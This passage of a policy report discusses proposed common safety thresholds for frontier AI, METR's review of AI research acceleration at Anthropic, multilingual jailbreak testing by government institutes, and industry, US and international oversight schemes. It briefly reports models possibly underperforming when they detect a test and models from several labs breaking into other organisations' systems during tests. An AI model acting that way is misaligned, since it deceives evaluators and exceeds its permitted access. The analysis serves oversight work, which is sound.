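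Real numbers for the formula are hard to find. Companies and police record cyberattacks, so researchers can correct a bad estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that nobody can observe how often people try, how often they succeed or how many people they harm. Experts have to estimate how a hypothetical attacker would do, and they have no records to check their estimates against.

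Current tests don't fill the gap either. A floor needs a test that the best models haven't already mastered, that several companies accept and that covers the whole chain. Each of the existing tests lacks at least one of these:

- Models have nearly mastered the standard questions about planning, so these can no longer separate one from another.
- On a test of practical virology, leading models score about 52% and human experts about 22%. But the test covers mainly one stage.
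- Anthropic's laboratory-planning trials cover most of the chain, but other groups can't repeat them.

The results of those trials are also hard to interpret. Participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. For Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had set as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, the results came without margins of error, and a model may perform below its ability when it detects a test, so the results are not firm evidence that helpfulness rose or fell between models.

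Anterola and colleagues describe a possible floor that uses expert estimates of AI's effect on each stage. It would apply if AI doubled the chance of a successful attack in at least one in ten simulations based on those estimates. The increase would have to come from help with obtaining, preparing or delivering the agent, which are mostly physical or practical problems, rather than from help with planning alone.

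That condition fits the evidence that physical steps are the main obstacle today. It could become a poor guide if AI tools that direct laboratory work through smart glasses or robots keep improving, because those steps would get easier too. The floor would also start much higher than California's law. It is designed for mass-casualty attacks, while the law applies to incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

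It seems right to leave the minimum threshold for biological risk blank, because a precise number based on guesses could give a developer false grounds for removing its filters. The leading companies have so far added protection when their tests couldn't rule out danger.

### A floor for automated AI research

For AI that speeds up AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure how fast a company's models are improving instead of estimating harm. A company would cross the floor if its progress were at least five times as fast as its past trend for at least three months.

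They chose these numbers by comparing the extra progress that OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds imply. If progress runs at r times the trend for t years, the extra progress, measured in years of normal progress, is

(r − 1) × t.

Anthropic's doubling for a year gives (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 extra year. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up also gives (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 1 extra year if "several months" means three. Anterola and colleagues chose the fivefold version because reaching it requires more advanced AI, so any company should be able to accept it as a minimum.

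To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic publishes its own version. Mythos Preview scored 161 on it, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. That is a pace of 43.6 points a year. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had gained 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 a year. The ratio is

43.6 / 16.4 = 2.66,

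so Mythos Preview did not cross the floor. They read the scores off a chart, but small errors wouldn't change the verdict. Even if all four were a point off in the least favourable direction, the ratio would be about 3.4. A weaker point is that the past trend in this example rests on just two models, although the method calls for a line fitted to all of a company's scores over a fixed period.

The formula reveals a gap in the rule. A company that ran at 4.9 times the trend for a whole year would gain almost four extra years of progress without crossing the floor, while a company that ran at 5 times the trend for three months would cross it after gaining only one. A limit of one extra year of progress would cover both cases. It would apply after a year at twice the normal pace, six months at three times, or three months at five times.

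The floor is also based on past progress, because a model's score shows how fast the company progressed before it had that model to help. The pace may already be higher by the time anyone calculates it. If outsiders rely on release dates, a company can also make its progress look slower by holding a model back.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 members of staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

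Anthropic's version of the capabilities index produced a similar result. Since October 2025, its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The whole interval is well below the proposed floor of 5. But a year at 1.9 times the old pace adds 0.9 years of extra progress, close to the one extra year that both companies' thresholds imply.

METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Its rough estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The cause matters for Anthropic's own threshold, which requires that automation could plausibly explain much of a doubling. The common floor has no such condition, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare defences whatever the cause.

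METR also had reasons to think its figure might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. Staff estimates were even harder to interpret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

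The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7, but METR got a higher number because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Three of these had finished training between July and October. An auditor who applied the common floor only to public models would have missed them.

Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said many of METR's conclusions matched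 his own.

Any shared measure of AI research faces a conflict because the best evidence that the research is accelerating may also show how to accelerate it. One solution is to let a trusted group see everything and publish only its conclusions, as METR did, but then the public has to rely on that group's judgement. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

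METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, because it relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed to provide much evidence about risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said the public version of the August report understated the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

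Zinner reports that Anthropic had told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Five days after METR published its findings, the company announced that it had met the threshold. It based this partly on the progress it expected from future models, which the common floor excludes.

At the same pace, Anthropic declared its threshold met while the proposed common floor was less than half reached. A minimum is partly meant to allow this, since it leaves Anthropic free to act earlier. But a floor set at the least demanding company's level would give the others little warning. If AI research starts to speed itself up, the time between a doubling and a fivefold increase in pace could be short. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

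### Government institutes test the same models

A common threshold is useful only if different testers get similar results from the same model. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to learn how to get such consistency across languages. Government AI institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain took part as members of an international network for measuring advanced AI.

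The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, some of them harmless. The institutes translated the prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, though they had only part of the set for some languages.

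Singapore's institute ran the tests in every language. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People who knew the language then did the same, and their judgment overrode the AI model's where the two differed.

Both models were somewhat less safe outside English, but each model's share of acceptable answers in every language was within about 10 to 15% of its English result. This was true of Kiswahili as well as more widely used languages such as Mandarin and Japanese. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks and strongest for intellectual property. The model seems to have mattered at least as much as the language, since acceptable answers exceeded 80% for one model and only 60% for the other, though the institutes didn't say which was which.

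Smaller differences are less reliable because most categories had only 100 prompts. At that sample size, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so a gap of five points between two languages in one category could easily be chance.

Language changed the scores in ways that had little to do with safety. Literal translations sometimes left English names in sentences in other languages, and some prompts referred to Japanese media figures whom people elsewhere might not know. In Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models more often produced invented or meaningless text. Such text doesn't help an attacker, but it doesn't show that the safeguard worked either, so the institutes added a "not applicable" category for such unclear cases.

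Refusals were also harder to count in some languages. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid saying no directly, which can be impolite. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, they sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. A judge that looked mainly for a refusal or a warning could score both kinds of answer wrongly. Vij and colleagues concluded that an AI judge is a promising starting point but that people still need to check its scores, especially on ambiguous answers. Some human judges also changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

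The institutes ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice to check the effect of settings, and found the results consistent enough to use a single run for the analysis. Japan and Australia also repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems, with slightly different software and hardware. The jailbreak scores are harder to compare with other published results because the institutes put the model's standing instructions and the user's message into one message. The original benchmark keeps them separate, which makes it clearer which instructions should take priority.

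The exercise used ordinary safety prompts on two fairly old models, so it provides little evidence about the abilities that the proposed floors are meant to catch. Some of its problems would also matter less in tests of those abilities. For example, a computer can check whether a model has taken over a simulated network, whatever language the model works in. Biology has no such automatic check, so a shared test of whether a model's advice would help an attacker would need expert judges who apply the same standard in every country.

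## Attempts to bind developers and governments to a common minimum

A shared test creates a common minimum only if developers have to take it and act on the result. In the second half of 2026, AI companies, the White House, members of Congress and several groups of governments all tried to establish such a requirement. Their schemes are easiest to compare by whom they cover, who sets the threshold, who checks whether companies meet it, what happens when they don't, and whether the scheme reaches open-weight and Chinese developers. As of early December, none of the schemes that companies had joined carried penalties, and the American proposals that did were still bills.

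### A standards body run by the companies

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum to work together on safety and industry standards. It publishes guidance, such as its brief on types of threshold, but the companies set their own thresholds and decide whether a model has crossed one.

By September 2026, three of the four founders wanted something firmer. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they planned to launch a new standards body, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). An article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, by 李 (2026), *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, describes what it would do:

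- support outside testing of models before release
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spell out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors
- set the benchmarks that decide which models need an evaluation

The companies had not decided whether SAFA should also test models. CAISI already does some testing for the US government, but some members of the working group doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up.

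*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the labs modelled the plan on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Most brokerages must belong to FINRA by law, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve most of its rules. FINRA can also fine members or bar them from the business. SAFA, by contrast, would start without government oversight, and its founders have not said what it could do to a member that broke the rules. If membership is voluntary, a company that dislikes a ruling could leave.

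The companies first wanted government backing. In July, Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body backed by the US government, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration, Stan reports. 李 adds that Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

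The first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Leaving them out would limit what SAFA could do about misuse because, as in the earlier example with five providers, stricter filters at most companies achieve little if the people they block can switch to a company with weaker filters.

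SAFA could do more about accidents. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all broke into other organisations' systems during tests, so shared rules for containing AI agents would help even if no Chinese company followed them. Meta's absence is a larger gap here than that of most open-model developers, because Meta has already had such an accident. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination and argues that each company should be responsible for its own products' safety.

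Some people in the industry told reporters they worry that SAFA might become a barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers who have no part in writing its standards. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum also said that companies and policymakers sometimes answer public concern by setting up a new organisation. That criticism is harder to dismiss because the founders have not published SAFA's enforcement powers. Still, even if it never punished anyone, a body that certified auditors and standardised incident reports would be useful to a future regulator.

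### Competition law and joint pauses

If companies agreed through such a body to slow down, they might break competition law. The Sherman Act, the main American statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to raise prices or limit output as illegal almost automatically, because customers get less and pay more. If three labs agreed to hold back their next models for six months, their customers would also get less. Courts are more lenient with technical standards and usually weigh their benefits against the harm to competition.

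| What rival developers agree to do | Likely risk under American competition law |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about an attack on their systems | Low, if they don't discuss prices or product plans |
| Use the same test for a dangerous ability | Fairly low, if any developer can use the test |
| Add the same safeguard once a model passes the test | Moderate, and higher if the cost shuts out small rivals |
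| Release no stronger model before an agreed date | High, because this limits output directly |

An agreement to limit output may be illegal even if its motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court replied, in effect, that competitors can't justify limiting competition by arguing that it is bad for the public. A temporary pause to finish safety tests is a more sympathetic case, but a company's lawyers couldn't be sure a court would agree.

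Sam Altman said in September that companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. He was probably right about much of what he and Dario Amodei had just agreed on, such as admitting independent evaluators, because each company can do these things alone. His claim is more doubtful for the coordinated limits on the pace of progress that Amodei also wanted.

Companies can avoid the antitrust problem by acting alone, as OpenAI did with its pauses and Anthropic with its six-week delay. A government can also remove it by setting the limit itself, since a company that obeys a regulation isn't making a deal with its rivals. SAFA would be weakest on this point because it would lack the federal approval that helps protect FINRA's rules from antitrust claims.

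According to the Manhattan Institute, the leading labs have asked Congress for a safe harbor that would legally protect them when they cooperate against security threats. These threats include model theft and distillation, in which a rival trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, a bill the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) announced in July, would allow some of this cooperation by letting developers share information about such threats and coordinate their responses. It includes protections against anti-competitive behaviour and would let the Attorney General seek injunctions.

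Under the Manhattan Institute's proposal, a lab that used the safe harbor would in return have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once they had passed independent risk evaluations. The institute hopes this would win back developers who now build on Chinese models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones.

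It concedes that few models may be suitable, because each would have to be good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the developer's trade secrets. If Chinese open models gained a dangerous ability, an American model strong enough to compete with them might fail its risk evaluation, leaving the developer with nothing suitable to release. The proposed protection concerns cooperation on safety and against theft, so whether it would cover a joint slowdown would depend on how Congress wrote it.

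### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The one-page accord describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common threshold, testing method or auditor.

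On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates. CNA (2026) reports the White House's account of the meeting, which lists SpaceX. The September reports instead listed xAI, which Elon Musk runs along with SpaceX.

| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for monitoring models, including whether they get into other systems unexpectedly |
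| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls; "aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance |

The order of these steps is awkward because the auditors should be in place a month before the standards they need. The board committees may also have to review compliance with standards that are only days old. The companies have only 28 days from the meeting to hire auditors, and few organisations can examine a frontier model well. An auditor could usefully start by checking whether the monitoring works, but without a common standard, one company's clean report won't mean the same as another's.

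The accord has no penalties for a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor. President Trump called it "morally binding". Senator Adam Schiff answered that voluntary rules would not hold because there was "too much profit motive" and too large a collective action problem, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. The race models describe the same collective action problem.

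Signing an accord at the White House does put some pressure on a company. In June the government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, so the companies know that officials can act without a new law. The accord also commits the signatories to keep meeting to develop standards, and it allows that its measures could later become law. But this pressure depends on what the administration wants at the time, so it doesn't give companies a fixed rule to follow or any assurance that their rivals will follow one.

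No Chinese developer signed the accord, and it is poorly suited to open-weight models, which Meta and Nvidia both release. Its controls can catch a problem while a company is still developing a model, but once the weights are public, neither the internal team nor the auditor can monitor what people do with them.

### Three bills in Congress

Three bills in Congress in early December would have gone much further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Trahan has since revised it, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the third, the SAFE AI Act, in November and a discussion draft in December.

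*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter *Transformer*, compares the three bills. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table uses that comparison, plus details of the July version of FRONTIER from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

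| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | No binding federal safety standards | The regulator, by approving each release | The government |
| Who tests | Independent organisations, which the government licenses in the July version | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What the government can do | Block dangerous models; in the July version, suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for companies that don't comply | Refuse approval | Block a release and impose civil penalties |
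| Other features | In the July version, duties depend on a company's revenue and resources | A licence for each advanced model | Liability for unintended actions against third parties; limits on the pace of development |

These powers would lead to different results when the evidence is unclear. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had models whose tests could not rule out help with biological weapons. A regulator that must approve each release, as under MONITOR, could hold such a model back until it had better evidence, but one that must show an imminent catastrophic risk, as in the July version of FRONTIER, probably could not. Licensing therefore gives more protection against unknown dangers, but also gives officials more power to delay a harmless product.

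Anthropic's own draft bill would make blocking a model harder still. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The draft would override some state laws, including California's, although Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER. Court review would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but an AI system that was already attacking other computers could do a lot of damage before the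 hearing ended.

SAFE goes furthest in regulating the speed of AI development. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, or limit the inputs to their development, and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues note that CAISI could use this power to ban, in effect, fully automated AI research. The power could also give legal force to something like the floor that Anterola and colleagues proposed for AI research, or to Gan's common rule on computing power. Companies would not need an antitrust exemption to comply with the limit, because the government would set it.

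The main weakness of SAFE is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. Those 18 months would see as much progress as about three years at the old rate, if the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic held. Some delay is hard to avoid, because the government would have to write the standards and hire people who can test against them.

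A company will be tempted to break any of these rules if breaking them is profitable enough. If it gains G from a violation and the regulator detects violations with probability p, a fine F removes the incentive only when

F > G / p.

If a company would earn an extra $200 million by releasing a model early, and the regulator would discover the violation one time in four, the fine would have to exceed $800 million to deter it. California's maximum is $1 million, so a federal law with similar fines would depend mostly on blocking orders and damage to the company's reputation. Better testing would raise the chance of discovery, so a smaller fine could have the same effect.

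It is less clear how much the bills could do about Chinese open-weight models. The July version of FRONTIER applies to any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A Chinese company that offered such a model to Americans would seem to be covered. But many capable open models may be trained with less computing power, and the government couldn't easily fine a company with no American assets or recall copies already on computers abroad. It has much more control over the American companies that host and distribute the weights.

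The bill's July text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) also defines catastrophe much as the state laws do. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not qualify, although that incident did a lot to create support for the bills.

None of the three bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January, after which their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 from January, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

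Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, so a veto is a real possibility. The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in several areas but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). SAFE has the advantage of a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. She supports outside checks on companies and says the bill leaves states room to set their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

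Others in Congress think all three bills are too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on AI that can match or exceed human abilities. When Amodei published his own outline for legislation on 30 November, Casar replied that slowing down was not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### Agreements between governments

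Several groups of governments have tried to bind developers that American law can't, because those developers have no business in the United States. The president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway initiated a call for control of frontier AI models, which leaders meeting at the United Nations published on 21 September. The leaders asked UN members to explore a new international institution that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds.

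Reports differ slightly on who signed the statement. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* lists 20 countries and the European Union, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the European Commission. The statement remained open to new signatures, which may explain the difference. Stanciuc reports that France, the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India did not sign, and France is also missing from the Straits Times' list.

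France signed the Paris declaration of 9 November and was the only new government on the first list, since the other five (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had already supported the September call. The declaration's larger contribution was to include companies. Ten signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026).

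| | September call | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Who joined | At least 20 countries and the EU | Six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups |
| Who sets the threshold | Possibly a new international institution | National authorities, within a common framework for evaluation |
| Who verifies | The institution, along with qualified outside evaluators | National authorities and independent third parties |
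| What happens on breach | States meet | National authorities oversee compliance |
| Open-weight and Chinese developers | No companies signed, and neither did China | Mistral AI and Hugging Face signed; no Chinese developer did |

The September call is more ambitious, but officials could more easily carry out the Paris declaration. Its signatories promised to publish their evaluation results in a standard format, leaving out sensitive findings, and to create a shared public collection of tests. They also want to use the network of government institutes that ran the joint tests in ten languages. These measures would help researchers compare models, but each country would still set its own safety standards. A company based in a country that has set none would have little to comply with. Google, Meta and xAI were not on the first list of signatories.

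A meeting triggered by a threshold would work only if governments could act quickly. In April 2026, two closed models completed the simulated corporate network attack that Anterola and colleagues chose for their cyber floor. Kimi K3 completed a similar attack in July, days before its developer published the weights. If the two tests are comparable, an institution that called a meeting in April would have had about three months before the ability became freely available. That is enough time to warn hospitals and power companies, but very little time to negotiate a treaty.

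Governments have so far moved much more slowly. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. More than two years later, the September call was still for states to explore an institution that could use those thresholds.

Britain did not sign the September call, but Stanciuc reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed ten principles for responsible development in December, after a meeting King Charles had hosted in Scotland. Most of these companies had also signed the White House accord, so the principles added more promises but few new participants.

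The United States and China have mostly dealt with each other directly. Senior officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety, but the pledge sets no threshold and gives neither side anything to verify. Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet four days later, with AI expected on the agenda. The Paris declaration in November mentioned five earlier efforts as preparation for cooperation, none of which was a US–China agreement.

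An agreement between the United States and China would matter more than any other, because their companies make most of the leading models and Chinese companies make the strongest open ones. It would also be difficult, because Trump dislikes regulation and wants to beat China, while Xi has encouraged open models. A narrow agreement, such as one to warn each other when an AI system escapes its developer's control, might be easier because it would not require either side to slow down.

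### Whether anyone can check

All these schemes assume that someone can tell whether a company has complied. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, questioned that assumption in June when it reviewed OpenAI's proposed federal framework. It argued that the most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. It also argued that some of the framework's duties have to come before others, although the framework reads as a list. The White House accord has the same problem with order, because its auditors are due before the standards.

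Supporters of licensed private evaluators accept much of this. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* concedes that researchers still can't say when they have tested a model enough to call it safe. It argues that a legal requirement would create a market, which would bring money and talent to a field that now depends on a few small groups such as METR and Apollo Research. On this view, giving CAISI more money would do less because CAISI would also lack the tests.

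That is a good argument for more evaluators, but they wouldn't necessarily be honest. Under Anthropic's draft bill, labs could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator might still go easy on a company in the hope of another contract. SAFE avoids this by using government staff, but the government has to compete for them with companies that pay far more. A combined approach could let private groups develop and run most tests while officials choose the evaluator and repeat a sample of the tests.

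Some duties could be imposed now because inspectors can already check them. For example, an inspector can check whether a company ran an agreed test with the agreed number of attempts, reported an incident on time, or trained a model without live internet access. These checks would catch a company that didn't comply, but they wouldn't prove that its model is safe. Judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is much harder, and a law that treated both kinds of check as equally reliable could give people false confidence.

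Checking another country's compliance is even harder. The inspecting government would need access to data centres, internal models and staff that a rival state would want to keep secret. Anthropic was reluctant to publish the evidence behind METR's findings even though it had invited METR in. Governments that distrust each other would probably demand more proof than METR did and offer less access than Anthropic did.

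### A pact without the leading states

Critics of the September call and the Paris declaration can fairly say that an agreement has little force if the United States and China stay out. A strict rule in Norway or Kenya does not apply to a model trained in California or Hangzhou unless the developer wants to do business in the country with the rule. If the developer releases the model's weights openly, people in that country may be able to use it without the developer doing business there.

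Supporters can reasonably reply that developers of closed models may comply even if their government stays out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed in Paris although the US government did not, and most large American developers have signed the EU's code. Few companies would give up the market of a group that includes the EU, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The group's members could also require hosts in their countries to check accounts and monitor for misuse of open models, wherever the developer is based. That wouldn't stop someone with a private copy, but it would cover many people who can't run a large model themselves.

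An early agreement can also give others something to join later. Both statements remain open to new signatures, and Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said governments must keep looking for ways to involve more countries. Some treaties take effect only once certain states have ratified them, so that no state has to accept limits while a rival does not. But a single holdout can then block the whole treaty. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests needs 44 named countries to ratify it, including the United States and China, and has never entered into force.
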